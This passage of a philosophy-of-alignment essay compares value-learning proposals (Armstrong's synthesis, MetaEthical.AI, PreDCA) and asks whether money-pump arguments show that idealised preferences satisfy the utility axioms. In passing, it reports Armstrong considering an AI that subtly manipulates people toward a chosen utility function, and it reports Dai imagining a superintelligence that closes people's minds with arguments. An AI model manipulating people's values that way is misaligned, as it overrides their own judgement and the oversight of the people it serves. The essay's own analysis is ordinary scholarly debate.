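He accepts that human preferences are nothing like a utility function, but he wants one anyway because utility functions are easier to apply in new situations. He also expects that powerful agents will soon make human preferences stable in some form, so he thinks it is better to choose a decent form than to drift into whichever one results. His utility function U can depend on the past, since people have preferences such as not speaking ill of the dead.

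### How much Armstrong's procedure idealises

Some of the repair corrects mistaken beliefs. If Ada wants to date someone because she wrongly thinks it would make her happy and respected, the AI gives weight to happiness and respect and steers her away from him. But Armstrong's method also makes many substantive changes, such as resolving contradictions and dropping desires the person disowns. It mostly leaves out the long reflection that other idealisers rely on to decide which changes to make. Armstrong says that U is not a philosophical ideal, and that a bigoted or selfish person will have a bigoted or selfish U unless her own meta-preferences oppose it.

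The 2018 version allowed somewhat more reflection. Suppose Ada has never thought about liposuction. She would oppose it if she first heard it described as a way for lazy people to cheat, and accept it if she first heard it described as a way for efficient people to optimise. The AI considers futures in which she forms a view without undue influence, and averages the weight she would give to avoiding liposuction. If that weight is 1 in half of the futures and 0 in the other half, the AI uses 0.5. But Ada will live in only one of those futures, and she will disagree with the AI's 0.5 whichever view she forms. The essay also lets these futures include philosophical arguments and the first steps of coherent extrapolated volition, but warns that the more weight the AI gives to them, the greater the risk of losing something important.

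Armstrong wants an adequate result and doesn't believe there is a best one. He relies on Ada's many existing preferences against disaster. An AI might reason that human relationships cause pain and abolish them, but Ada already thinks that total loneliness would be terrible, and the synthesis includes this judgement. This is a good defence against disasters that people can already recognise, but it helps less with outcomes that nobody has thought about, or that people would see as terrible only after a lot of thought.

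Wei Dai's criticisms focus on this second kind. Armstrong's method has to extend each partial preference to every possible universe, and Armstrong initially suggested that standard machine learning could do it. Dai replied that he values positive conscious experiences but has no idea how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system is having one. People try to answer such questions by doing philosophy, which nobody knows how to get a machine to do well. Armstrong agreed that current machine learning wasn't up to the task, though he thought the difficulty belonged to the earlier step of connecting brain activity with the world. His later work addresses part of it. AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a research podcast episode, describes the problem of extending a concept sensibly to new situations, such as deciding whether a new combination of sausage and bread is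 a hot dog, which is presumably much easier than deciding whether an alien computer is conscious.

Dai's larger worry was that the method would lock in people's values before anyone knew how to examine them. If there is a true moral theory and most people's meta-preferences would never lead them to it, the synthesis would give most of the universe to people pursuing the wrong things, which Dai would consider a terrible outcome. He would worry less if the person were a careful moral philosopher such as William MacAskill. But MacAskill wants to find out his values by doing philosophy, so the AI would have to learn philosophy from him to extract his meta-preferences correctly.

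Armstrong answered that when someone's meta-preferences are terrible, he would give more weight to her ordinary preferences. He doubted that moral realism, the view that there are moral facts independent of what anyone wants, was coherent. He was still willing to add some realist assumptions to the method, because he thought this would only shift the result slightly, from one adequate outcome to another. The method would probably give MacAskill a U that he found understandable but rather ad hoc. These answers reduce the danger from bad meta-preferences by letting the designers overrule them, so the result depends more on the designers' judgement. They don't address the objection that the designers' judgement also needs examining.

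Dai hoped that people would eventually understand philosophical method as well as mathematical method, or else that governments and companies would coordinate so that competition didn't force anyone to lock in human values early. Another participant pointed out that we must eventually hand over to some procedure, and wondered how we would recognise a better one. That is a fair question, but it isn't a reason to hand over now.

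*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's “Research Agenda v0.9”* makes the more practical objection that people often make claims about how to reason about their values that would be disastrous if an AI acted on them, and this proposal gives such claims control over everything below them. Separate answers to short questions may be a particularly bad source of these claims, because the restriction that protects Ada from manipulation also keeps her from seeing how her principles work together and reconsidering them.

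Ada might also reject her U simply because a machine had told her what she really wanted. Armstrong treats this as an unsolved problem. He suggests involving people in constructing U so that they are more willing to accept it, and at one point considers having the AI subtly manipulate them towards a U that we are confident is safe. A reader asked why the AI shouldn't just let people change their U.

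### Higher-order decisions in MetaEthical.AI

June Ku's MetaEthical.AI gives people's own standards for revising their values a much larger role. Ku set it out in *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* (2019), with open-source code that defines each step. The code assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and of every adult human brain in it. Ku thinks nearly all of it is computable in principle, though the time required might be "super-duper exponentially exponential".

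The AI first treats a brain as a physical system and looks for a decision algorithm that the brain implements. A decision algorithm has beliefs, preferences and rules for choosing, whereas the physical description has only causes and effects. The two descriptions have to match over time. If brain state b leads to brain state b′, then translating b into beliefs and preferences and running the algorithm for one step must give the same decision as translating b′.

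Many algorithms might pass this test, so Ku lists further requirements in *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*. The best algorithm compresses the brain's behaviour well, has coherent probabilities, chooses suitable means to its ends, and explains as much of the brain as possible. Philosophers call this kind of interpretation charitable, and Ku's proposal relies on charity as its normative assumption. The anti-greedy Ada fails badly because she always chooses the worst means to her ends. The Ada who loves exactly what she does is harder to exclude because she is perfectly rational. Ku has to rely on the other requirements to show that this account explains less of what goes on inside Ada's brain than one with ordinary beliefs and goals.

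The second stage idealises the inferred values. According to Ku, people decide what to value and how to decide, and they have higher-order utility functions that set the standard for these decisions. A brain's *rational utility function* is the one it would arrive at if it made these higher-order decisions better, without unrelated distortions of its values. To find it, the AI simulates every way the person could continue from now. It gives a continuation more weight if it is likely, if it satisfies her higher-order standards well, and if she remains recognisably the same agent. It then combines the utility functions of all the continuations.

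Take Harriet, who wants her co-worker to suffer and wishes she didn't. Suppose she has three possible continuations, and the AI multiplies the three scores to get each weight:

| Continuation | Likelihood | Meets her standards | Same agent | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She thinks it over and loses the desire | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.162 |
| She carries on as before | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.140 |
| A head injury makes her cruel to everyone | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.001 |

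The kinder Harriet has just over half of the total weight, although she is less than a third as likely as the unchanged Harriet. This answers Carlsmith's question about why Harriet's meta-preference should take priority over her cruelty, but only by assumption, because Ku built that priority into the weights.

Finally, the AI restates each person's rational utility function in terms of events in the world, so that it can compare the functions across people, and combines them into a single goal. One reader noticed that Ku's method for combining them ranked outcomes without measuring how much better one was than another. It therefore couldn't determine whether a middling outcome for certain was better than an even chance of the best or the worst. Ku agreed and said that the functions would have to range over lotteries, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's do.

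MetaEthical.AI includes far more substantive idealisation than Armstrong's synthesis, because its simulated people can spend time changing their ultimate values. The outcome then depends on which changes count as distortions. Ku defines a distortion as a change in values that doesn't come from satisfying the person's higher-order standards, and expects this to cover noise, biases and mere associations. A critic objected that what one person considers a bias another may consider a taste, and that these distortions are much of what makes people unique. Ku replied that a standard could take a person's present character into account, and that different people may have somewhat different standards. This would protect Ada's odd attachments if she has a standard that favours them, but they may not last if she has no such standard.

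Dai's worry about unexamined values takes a different form here, because the procedure does examine Harriet's ordinary values. It can also examine a higher-order standard, but only by using her other standards. Ku compares a rejected standard to a reason that other reasons have overruled. If all of someone's standards favour trusting a particular holy book, the AI would give the most weight to continuations of her that trust it more and more consistently. Ku takes no official position on what people's higher-order standards are, but suspects that they amount to some version of reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and their judgements about cases until the two fit. If so, most people would examine their values fairly thoroughly. That is an empirical guess about human brains, and the procedure would lock in the result even if the guess was wrong.

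A commenter on *25 min talk on metaethical AI with questions from Stuart* doubted that an AI could first discover human values and later fit them into its model of the world. Ku answered that the definition is meant to specify correctly what values are, while a real AI would estimate them from ordinary data about people, using whatever shortcuts it had. This answer makes the assumption of unlimited computing power less worrying, but the AI would still need to understand the definition well enough to know what it was estimating.

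### Detecting agents with PreDCA

Vanessa Kosoy presented PreDCA (precursor detection, classification and assistance) in 2022. It is designed to identify the person as well as their values. The proposal builds on infra-Bayesian physicalism, her mathematical framework for an AI that reasons about a universe containing itself. She explains the framework in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022). Kosoy later developed PreDCA under the name physicalist superimitation.

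The AI starts with a hypothesis about the physical universe and works out which programs are running in it. Very roughly, a program is running if the physical facts would have been different had the program given a different output. The AI then asks which of these programs are agents, and what each agent's utility function is. It scores each candidate function U by

2^(−K(U)) / q(U),

where K(U) is the length in bits of the shortest description of U, and q(U) is the probability that a randomly chosen policy would do at least as well by U's standard as the program does. A function scores highly if it is simple and the program is unusually good at maximising it.

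If "win" takes 30 bits to describe, and a random policy has one chance in 2¹⁰⁰ of playing as well as a strong chess program, then "win" scores 2⁷⁰ as that program's goal. "Lose" takes about as many bits, but nearly every random policy is at least as good at losing, so it scores about 2⁻³⁰. The formula therefore rules out the reversed pair, which simplicity alone could not do. This relies on PreDCA's normative assumption that agents are good at getting what they want.

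The greedy pair causes more trouble. One reader considered a function like the one in Shah's construction, which rewards only acting exactly as a particular brain would. Suppose the chess program takes 1,000 bits to describe and makes so many moves that a policy choosing at random has only one chance in 2³⁰⁰⁰ of matching them all. "Act exactly like this program" then scores about 2²⁰⁰⁰, far more than "win". The reader had assumed that all sequences of actions were equally likely. If the random choice favours simple policies instead, a policy with a 1,000-bit description has a probability of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which cancels the penalty for the length of the function's description. The function then scores only about 1, and "win" scores higher if a random policy still has only one chance in 2¹⁰⁰ of playing as well. The result therefore depends heavily on how the AI picks policies for comparison.

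The formula may mistake human errors for preferences. Ada always leaves her tax return until the last night and regrets it. Suppose that including a love of last-minute work adds 20 bits to the description of her utility function, but makes it 2³⁰ times less likely that a random policy would do as well as she does. The score rises by a factor of 2¹⁰, and the AI concludes that she likes doing her taxes at midnight. Random slips don't cause this problem, because describing them takes too many bits. Consistent biases might, and they are the mistakes that made the inference hard in the first place.

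Once it has found the agents, the AI looks for its precursors, meaning agents that could have prevented it from existing by acting differently. Its programmers and its user should be among them. The classification step then has to exclude unwanted precursors, such as hypothetical beings who might be simulating the AI to control it. In the assistance step, the AI maximises the utility function of the remaining precursors. One of Kosoy's main concerns was that the definition of a precursor might have major conceptual holes.

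PreDCA does very little substantive idealisation. It can correct Ada's false beliefs and clumsy choices, because it pursues her goals with the AI's knowledge and skill. But it assumes that she already has a utility function to find, roughly as Carlsmith does with Clippy. If her values are as contradictory as Francene's, the formula still returns whichever functions score best, and she doesn't get to reflect on which contradictions to resolve or how. Maximising her U might give her time to reflect if she already values reflection. If she doesn't, the AI has no reason to wait for her to change her mind, so the danger of locking in unexamined values seems greater here than in MetaEthical.AI.

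Another critic hoped that Kosoy would not decide alone that computational superimitation, a recent version, was ready and use it to build a superintelligence. Kosoy replied that she would first want a much more developed theory and tests on smaller models that researchers could inspect. She would support a global moratorium that also applied to her, but without one she wouldn't promise to wait for an academic consensus she expects never to come. Her tests could show whether the AI had found the function that best fits Ada's behaviour, but not whether Ada would still endorse it after more thought.

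## Whether idealised preferences would satisfy the axioms

Most of these proposals end in a single function U, so they require Ada's preferences after reflection to obey the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Thinking for longer doesn't guarantee this. The usual argument for expecting it is that if Ada's preferences break an axiom, someone can offer her a series of choices in which she does what she prefers each time and still ends up worse off, by her own standards, than she could have been. According to this argument, an ideal deliberator would notice this and revise her preferences until it could no longer happen, at which point they would satisfy the axioms.

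The argument fails if some violations are harmless, or if a good deliberator could have reason to keep a harmful one.

### Paying for a ticket you already have

A series of choices that exploits someone's preferences in this way is called a money pump. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) begins with a version of the first published example, from 1955. A job candidate has a contract for a full professorship at $5,000. He prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 because it pays much more. He prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant professorship because it is more prestigious and pays only slightly less. For the same reason, he prefers the full professorship to the associate professorship. The dean charges him $20 for each swap, so after three swaps he has his original contract and $60 less.

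This works only on someone who treats each offer as the last. If the candidate knows which offers are coming, he can see that he would pay for the third swap, so accepting the second would lead him back to the full professorship. He likes that less than the assistant professorship he now holds, so he stops after one swap.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, found a pump that catches people who look ahead. It works on Francene, who prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York. Suppose she has a ticket to New York and would give up $20 rather than go to San Francisco instead. A travel agent tells her in advance about three offers:

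1. She can pay $20 to keep her ticket and end the conversation.
2. If she refuses, she can swap her ticket for one to San Francisco, free.
3. If she refuses again, she can swap it for one to Los Angeles, free. If she turns this down too, she keeps New York and pays nothing.

Francene works backwards. At the third offer she would take Los Angeles, since she prefers it to New York. The second offer is therefore a choice between San Francisco and Los Angeles, and she would take San Francisco. That makes the first offer a choice between San Francisco and New York for $20, so she pays the $20 for New York. She could have kept the same ticket for free by refusing all three offers. Gustafsson shows that a longer series of offers could cost someone like her more than $1,000,000.

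More knowledge won't always remove a cycle. In another of Gustafsson's examples, you can't taste the difference between coffee with one lump of sugar and coffee with two, or between two lumps and three. When you can't taste a difference, you prefer less sugar. But you can tell one lump from three, and you prefer three. You therefore prefer one lump to two, two to three, and three to one. You already know everything relevant about the coffee, so you can remove the cycle only by changing your preferences.

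Francene might try to answer the money-pump argument by redescribing the outcomes, so that a trip to New York that she paid for needlessly counts as a different outcome from an ordinary one. Gustafsson's reply relies on a principle beyond the axioms, namely that we should distinguish two outcomes only if it can be rational to care about the difference. He thinks it is irrational to care about being money-pumped for its own sake.

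Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, raises a better objection, about an AI with circular preferences that is designing its successor. In Francene's case, suppose she reforms by ranking New York first and Los Angeles last. She will then sometimes pay to exchange Los Angeles for New York, which by her current preferences is paying for a worse holiday. Every other reform also looks bad by her current preferences. I still expect a good deliberator to reform somehow, because none of Francene's preferences favours paying $20 for a ticket she already has. But those preferences don't determine which reform she should choose.

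The money pump rules out only cycles of strict preference. Gustafsson's arguments for the rest of Transitivity and for Independence assume Completeness, so a great deal depends on that axiom.

### Two careers and a $500 rise

Wedgwood, in *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, borrows an example from the philosopher John Broome. Suppose Ada is choosing between a career in the army and one in the church, and prefers neither. The army then offers her $500 more. She prefers the better-paid army career to the original one, but she still doesn't prefer it to the church.

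If Ada had been indifferent at the start, U(army) would equal U(church). Since U(army + $500) is greater than U(army), it would also be greater than U(church), and the extra money would have made her prefer the army. It didn't, so she was not indifferent. She has a gap in her preferences, which violates Completeness. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument.

If Ada were indifferent between the church and each version of the army career, she would violate Transitivity instead, because she prefers one of those versions to the other. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, analyse this argument and two close relatives, and conclude that such cases arguably threaten rational choice only if the underlying preferences are complete. If her preferences are incomplete, Ada can still choose sensibly by never picking an option when she prefers another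 one on offer.

Idealisation would close the gap if Ada hesitates only because she doesn't know what the two lives would be like. We could tell her about every posting and every sermon, and then offer the $500 again. But she would learn only how much danger and companionship each life contains, not how much danger the companionship is worth. Full information might even widen the gap, by showing her how different the two lives are. Wedgwood cites James Joyce's view that some goods have no common measure, and that a person who believes this can rationally have no preference between them. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (Lederman 2023) quotes the economist Robert Aumann, who in 1962 called Completeness perhaps the most questionable of the axioms, and hard to accept even as an ideal.

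Wedgwood also points out that the axioms demand preferences among infinitely many lotteries, which no finite mind could hold. Gustafsson answers that a pocket calculator doesn't store every sum but uses a short procedure to work out the one you ask for, and a person could rank options in the same way. This solves the storage problem, but a calculator already has a rule for adding. Ada may have no rule for weighing danger against companionship, and giving her one would be substantive idealisation.

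### Whether a gap leaves anyone worse off

Suppose Ada has the army job and can swap it for the church, then swap the church for the same army job at $500 less. She has no preference against either swap, but if she makes both, she loses $500 for nothing. Decision theorists call this course of action dominated because another available one is better in some respect she cares about and worse in none.

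The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that no theorem shows that agents who don't maximise expected utility must pursue dominated strategies. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem isn't about such strategies. Dutch-book theorems, which concern sets of bets that guarantee a loss, constrain a person's beliefs but not her preferences. The complete class theorem does concern domination, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. Some critics replied that these are obviously theorems about coherence. Thornley answered that the label doesn't matter if none of them establishes the claim, and he seems to be right. The case for Completeness therefore rests on money-pump arguments, which need further assumptions about how people choose over time.

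Thornley avoids the money pump with a policy of never choosing an option that you like less than one you have already turned down. Under this policy, once Ada has given up the army job at full pay, she may keep the church job but may not go back to the army for less pay.

If she knows all the offers in advance and her strict preferences are transitive, this policy never makes her act against a preference. To do so, it would have to forbid some option X because she likes X less than the job she gave up, and leave her only an option Y that she likes even less than X. Both X and Y would then be worse than the job, so she would never have given it up.

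Gustafsson denies that rationality requires Ada to follow such a policy. He holds that only the options still open to her should matter, a principle he calls Decision-Tree Separability. By the second swap she can no longer get the army job at full pay, so on his view it is as irrelevant as money already spent. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that this principle treats people as if they had no memory. The objection seems to fail, since Ada can remember the lost job and still wonder why it should affect her choice now.

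He then constructs a pump that is harder to escape, using a rule of caution. The rule forbids a step that could leave you with something worse than the alternative and could not leave you with anything better, where "could" covers every later choice that isn't irrational. Ada again has the army job, and learns that she will get up to four offers:

1. Pay $100 to keep the job and end the offers.
2. Pay $200 to keep the job and end the offers.
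3. Swap the job for the church, free.
4. Swap the job for the church and pay $100. If she refuses this as well, she keeps the job and pays nothing.

At the fourth offer she might accept or refuse, since a $100 difference isn't enough to give her a preference between the options. Refusing the third could therefore cost her $100 and couldn't get her anything she prefers to the church, so if she is cautious, she accepts it. The second offer is then a choice between the army at a cost of $200 and the church, and again she might choose either. Refusing the first offer could thus leave her in the army and $200 poorer, and couldn't get her anything she prefers to the army at a cost of $100. So she pays the $100, although she could have kept the job for free by refusing all four offers.

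Thornley's policy also blocks this pump. If Ada has refused to pay $100 for the job, she won't pay $200 for it, and if she has refused the church when it was free, she won't pay for it. She can therefore safely refuse the first offer. Gustafsson replies that it wouldn't be irrational for Ada to abandon the policy later, so she shouldn't rely on it now.

Thornley is mainly interested in what advanced AI systems will do, so he can concede that rationality doesn't require the policy. A theory of idealised preferences can't set rationality aside, because its deliberator has to reason well. But Ada needs only to know that she will follow the policy, not that rationality requires it, and Gustafsson agrees that the later choices it recommends are not irrational. Francene can't avoid the problem this way, because to keep New York for free she would have to turn down Los Angeles at the last offer,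 when she prefers Los Angeles. The case against gaps is therefore much weaker than the case against cycles, although Bales suspects that it succeeds as a prediction about AI.

### Harmless violations and reluctant reformers

According to Bales, nobody has produced a money pump for Continuity. Suppose Ada won't accept any chance, however small, of a history that contains endless suffering. She would pay a penny to remove a 10% chance of it, and also a penny to remove a one-in-a-trillion chance. Many people would find the second payment extravagant, but she doesn't suffer a guaranteed loss, because each penny buys her a smaller chance of what she fears most. She might keep these preferences after long reflection, and then no function from histories to real numbers would represent them.

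Bales also doubts that pressure to be competent would remove every exploitable preference from an AI, and some of his reasons apply to people. Exploitable preferences do no harm if nobody exploits them, and effort spent on consistency could go on something more useful. Gustafsson can reply that exploitability matters as a sign of irrationality, whether or not anyone loses money. Greater intelligence may also make consistency harder. Many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than humans do, perhaps because humans draw finer distinctions and so have more preferences to keep consistent. An idealised person with full information would draw far more distinctions still.

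Groups have an additional problem. In Bales's example, Alice, Bob and Carol sit on a company board and vote on three plans:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

Each board member has transitive preferences, but the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, by two votes to one each time. If the simulated colleagues in Christiano's proposal settled questions by majority vote, they could end up in Francene's position however wise each of them was.

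Economists often attribute violations of the axioms to quick, automatic thinking, and expect slower, logical thinking to correct them. Staras (2019) observes that economists have made very little effort to explain what this logical thinking is, or how it leads to preferences that satisfy the axioms. Most accounts of idealisation have the same gap, because they give the deliberator time and information and assume that consistency will follow.

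### What a preference is

Wedgwood attacks the argument differently, by asking which mental state the axioms apply to. He criticises the neo-Humean view that rational choices maximise expected utility and that utility measures only how strongly a person prefers things. He considers three things "preferring" might mean.

Preferring one thing to another might mean liking it more. We like or dislike particular parts of a situation, and these feelings often conflict, so they don't form a consistent ranking. You can be drawn to reading John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* because it is illuminating, and put off because it is 600 pages of earnest prose. Wedgwood sees nothing irrational in such mixed feelings.

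Preferring one thing to another might mean choosing it over the other. If only the army and the church are available, Ada counts both as acceptable choices. If a better-paid army career is available too, she rules out the original army career but not the church. Judged by her choices, she now prefers the church to the original army career, though she didn't before. No fixed utilities for the two careers fit both situations. This argument is less convincing, because she rules out the original army career on account of the better-paid one, not the church. A neo-Humean could avoid the problem by counting only choices between two options.

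Finally, preferring A to B might mean judging A to be better, but simply believing that A is better isn't enough. Suppose you are 51% sure that A is better than B by 1 unit, and 49% sure that B is better than A by 100. You should choose B even though you think A is probably better, because B's expected goodness is higher by 0.49 × 100 − 0.51 × 1 = 48.49 units. Preferring could instead mean ranking options by their expected goodness. Such preferences do satisfy the coherence axioms, but Wedgwood argues that they make utility redundant, because your beliefs about goodness already determine what you prefer. He concludes that preferences as neo-Humeans conceive of them can't be measured by a utility function.

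Idealisation helps with the first of these meanings, since a person who has reflected for years has presumably done more than consult her likings. But it pushes her towards the last one. Christiano defines U(w) as how good he would judge w to be. That causes no trouble for someone who thinks there are facts about goodness to discover, but it is awkward for the idealising subjectivists Carlsmith examines, who hold that a thing's value to Ada comes from her idealised attitudes. If those attitudes are themselves beliefs about what is valuable, the theory needs an account of what the beliefs are about.

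### A set of functions in place of one

If the gaps in Ada's preferences survive reflection, we can represent her preferences with a set of utility functions. She prefers one lottery to another only if every function gives the first a higher expected utility. For example, the set might contain one function that gives more weight to what the army offers and another that gives more weight to what the church offers. Teaching is a third possible career.

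| Career | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| Army | 10 | 8 |
| Army + $500 | 10.1 | 8.1 |
| Church | 8 | 10 |
| Teaching | 8.5 | 8.5 |

Both functions rank the better-paid army career above the original one, so Ada prefers it. They rank the army and the church differently, even with the extra 0.1, so the set reproduces the gap that no single function could. The set also ranks some lotteries. For example, Ada prefers an even chance of the better-paid army career or the church, which has an expected utility of 9.05 on both functions, to an even chance of the original army career or the church, which has 9 on both.

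Two rules that Wedgwood treats as equivalent disagree about what Ada may choose. On the first, an option is rational if at least one function ranks it highest. When the choice is between the original army career, the church and teaching, this rule excludes teaching, which neither function puts first. The second rule, from which he derives the first, is more permissive and lets her choose any option unless she prefers another available one. It allows teaching, since neither the army nor the church ranks above it on both functions.

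With the same numbers, an even chance of the army or the church has an expected utility of 9 on both functions, and teaching has 8.5 on both. Ada therefore prefers the lottery to teaching, even though she prefers neither the army nor the church to teaching.

Lederman finds this hard to accept. He proposes an axiom called Negative Dominance: if you prefer one lottery to another, you must prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. He proves that this axiom conflicts with Independence when gaps are common enough, and he constructs a consistent theory that keeps Negative Dominance and gives up Independence. On that theory, a set of expected utility functions no longer represents Ada's preferences.

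*A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) uses Negative Dominance to argue that the ranking of outcomes by goodness has no gaps. It acknowledges that the most natural reply is to reject Negative Dominance, especially for people who think a gap means it is indeterminate which of several complete rankings is correct. This reply suits Ada if reflection has left open which utility function is hers, because the lottery beats teaching on either function, but it suits her less well if her final view is that the careers can't be compared.

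An AI that uses a set of utility functions to act on Ada's behalf has clear instructions only where the functions agree. For example, it should never cut her army pay for nothing, but it would need a further rule to choose between the army and the church for her. One such rule is to let her decide.

### Coherence as a standard

Although Demski objects to functions over histories, he defends utility theory as an account of idealised values. In a comment on the online essay *What are we assuming about utility functions?*, he grants that it describes actual people badly. He treats it as a theory of what people can coherently value on reflection, supported jointly by money pumps, Dutch books and representation theorems. Prospect theory, a psychological model of how people evaluate gambles, fits experiments better, but there is no comparable argument that people should want an AI to represent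 their values that way.

He adds that approximating inconsistent preferences with a utility function may lose little, since nobody could fully satisfy them anyway. In further comments, he says that he doesn't fully accept these arguments and that there may be a strong case for extrapolating people's preferences as little as possible. Another participant gives an example of what a utility function might get wrong. He loves his children and likes chocolate. At any given moment, he is much more likely to be fed up with his children than to not want chocolate, so his preference for chocolate is more consistent. He still wants an AI to prioritise his children, but he doesn't know how to state a general rule that would make it do so.

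Demski's defence works best for Francene. She can't act on all her preferences at once, so a function that drops one of them takes away little that she could have kept. The defence works less well for Ada's gap, because she can act on all the preferences she has without contradiction. A single function would have to put an exact price on the difference between the army and the church. If that price happened to be $499, an AI that maximised the function would send her into the army for an extra $500.

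## Whether idealisation has a single result

Suppose reflection closes every gap in Ada's preferences and they now satisfy all four axioms. She has a utility function, but she could have ended up with a different one if she had heard the same arguments in another order or followed another procedure that seemed just as reasonable. Even if every order and procedure gave Ada the same function, her brother could still reach a different one through his own reflection.

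### The order of the arguments

Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Meaning of Right*, treats people's present values as approximating the morality they would have if they heard all the arguments. On his account, when two people argue about what is right, each is estimating what they would come to believe if they knew every empirical fact and had a million years to think. He adds that this holds only to the extent that the extrapolation is coherent.

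Marcello Herreshoff replied in the comments that he saw no reason to expect coherence even from one person. Human values come from a jumble of evolved drives, and the arguments a person comes to trust may depend on her mood at the time and the order in which she hears them, whereas a column of figures has the same total in whatever order you add it. Parts of the brain sometimes compete to settle a moral dilemma, and a cup of coffee might change the outcome.

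Suppose history A is magnificent, B is safe and comfortable but dull, and C is bleak. Ada ends up with U(A) = 1 and U(C) = 0, but her U(B) depends on the order in which she hears the arguments. If she hears the case for security first, she becomes suspicious of anyone who gambles with whole futures, and U(B) = 0.6. If she hears the case for ambition first, she comes to see mere comfort as a waste of a universe, and U(B) = 0.2. In both cases she has heard the same arguments and knows the same facts. If she is then offered either B for certain or an even lottery over A and C, which has an expected utility of 0.5, she takes B in the first case and the lottery in the second.

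We could try averaging the two functions. Equal weights give B a utility of

0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4,

so B loses to the lottery. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give

0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.52,

so B wins. Neither function contains the weights, because each represents only what Ada prefers at the end of one route. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay suggested weighting each result by the proportion of starting points and orders that lead to it. But then we have to decide which starting points and orders to count, and Ada's final preferences don't settle that either.

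The average also depends on the units, which are arbitrary. If we multiply the first function by four and keep equal weights, B averages (2.4 + 0.2) ÷ 2 = 1.3 and the lottery averages (2 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 1.25, so B now beats the lottery. We could require both functions to run from 0 to 1, but then we would be assuming that the gap between A and C matters equally to both versions of Ada. Armstrong's synthesis and Ku's MetaEthical.AI both average over a person's possible futures, so they have to make this kind of choice too.

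Herreshoff asked what would happen if there were more than one basin of attraction, a region of possible views from which every line of thought leads to the same place. If there are two basins, Ada's result depends on which one she ends up in. If there are none, her views keep changing and the procedure never produces a function. Yudkowsky had already allowed for some of this in 2004, which he called spread, but he expected enough agreement to work with.

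Wei Dai found Herreshoff's argument convincing. He imagined a hostile superintelligence looking for an argument that would make you adopt one morality and then stop listening to arguments for others. If it could also make someone else do the same with a different morality, whoever spoke first would determine the outcome. This example is slightly unfair, because an idealisation procedure could exclude speakers who aim to close people's minds. But somebody has to write the rule that excludes them, and many sincere arguments also lead people to distrust later objections.

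### Different ways to improve the same person

Even if the order of the arguments is fixed, idealisers still have to choose what kind of mind hears them. They usually want Ada to be more intelligent, but Ngo thinks it plausible that there is no canonical way to scale a human up. He came to this view in a conversation with a friend, who said that accepting a contradiction in your values is like accepting that 51 is prime. Ngo thought that moral preferences were more like tastes in food. The friend answered that if Ngo were far more intelligent, with a brain many times larger, such a contradiction would break his thinking. Ngo replied that a much smarter mind could still be a collection of loosely connected parts, as human minds are.

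If Ngo is right, "make Ada ten times as intelligent" doesn't specify a single change. Engineers could improve her memory, speed up her deliberate reasoning, or refine the quick reactions that, on some accounts of the mind, drive most of what people do. An Ada with better memory or faster reasoning might dismiss her tenderness for old buildings as sentimental, while an Ada with sharper reactions might come to organise her life around it. Ngo offers an intuition, not a proof, and it doesn't show how far apart the results would be. But it does put the burden of proof on anyone who assumes there is only one result.

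The designs for simulated deliberation differ. Christiano's uses an unlimited computer, QACI uses short intervals, and ARC's uses a chain of delegates. It would be surprising if all three led Ada to exactly the same figure for B. Yudkowsky wanted an extrapolation that could bridge at least the gap between Archimedes and the modern world, but he thought it an open question whether Archimedes could cross that gap by thinking alone in a spacesuit.

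### Lives that nobody can compare from the inside

Some facts about a life may be available only to the person who lives it. Sobel (1994) argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that this makes it unworkable to define a person's good by her fully informed preferences.

Sobel holds that people can evaluate some lives only by experiencing them, and that experiencing one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. Suppose Ada has to choose between a silent convent and a career as a touring musician. If she tours for thirty years and then enters the convent, she will experience the silence as a musician who has lost her audience. If she enters the convent first, she will experience the crowds as a former nun. Neither order teaches her what both lives are like for someone who has known nothing else.

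Sobel considers amnesia the most plausible way around this. Ada lives one life, forgets it, lives the other, and recovers all her memories at the end. But suddenly remembering the convent while also remembering the tours may be very unlike living there, so she could still misjudge that life. The process might also drive her mad, and an Ada robust enough to survive it might be too different from the real Ada to advise her.

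An essay by the pseudonymous crazy88 and a co-author applies these objections, and two more of Sobel's, to coherent extrapolated volition. First, Ada's standpoint keeps changing, so there is a fully informed Ada for each moment, and these Adas may disagree. Picking the one from day 387 would be arbitrary. Second, an adviser who has known perfection may see ordinary life as we would see life after severe brain damage, and conclude that the real Ada would be better off dead.

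Connie Rosati reached similar conclusions in 1995. She doubted that one person could have all the traits needed to appreciate every life, since a trait that helps someone see the appeal of one life may keep them from seeing the appeal of another. Norlin (1995), reviewing her article, reports that she also argued that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. An adviser who had learned what a thousand lives are like might share so few of Ada's concerns that Ada would have no reason to listen.

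In *Against utilitarianism*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern replies that Sobel's argument requires a judge who never makes mistakes. Judges applying any moral theory will sometimes be wrong, so this standard would defeat every theory, not just the ones Sobel has in mind. Gwern also describes a thesis in which Anton Tupa argues that a judge could assess a life from facts about it, without taking up the point of view of the person living it. A commenter adds that some comparisons are easy, since anyone can tell that a person who spends a day reading a good book has a better day than one who spends it being attacked by angry baboons. Another replies that anyone can also tell that certain computer programs will stop, although Alan Turing proved that no method for telling whether a program will stop works for all programs.

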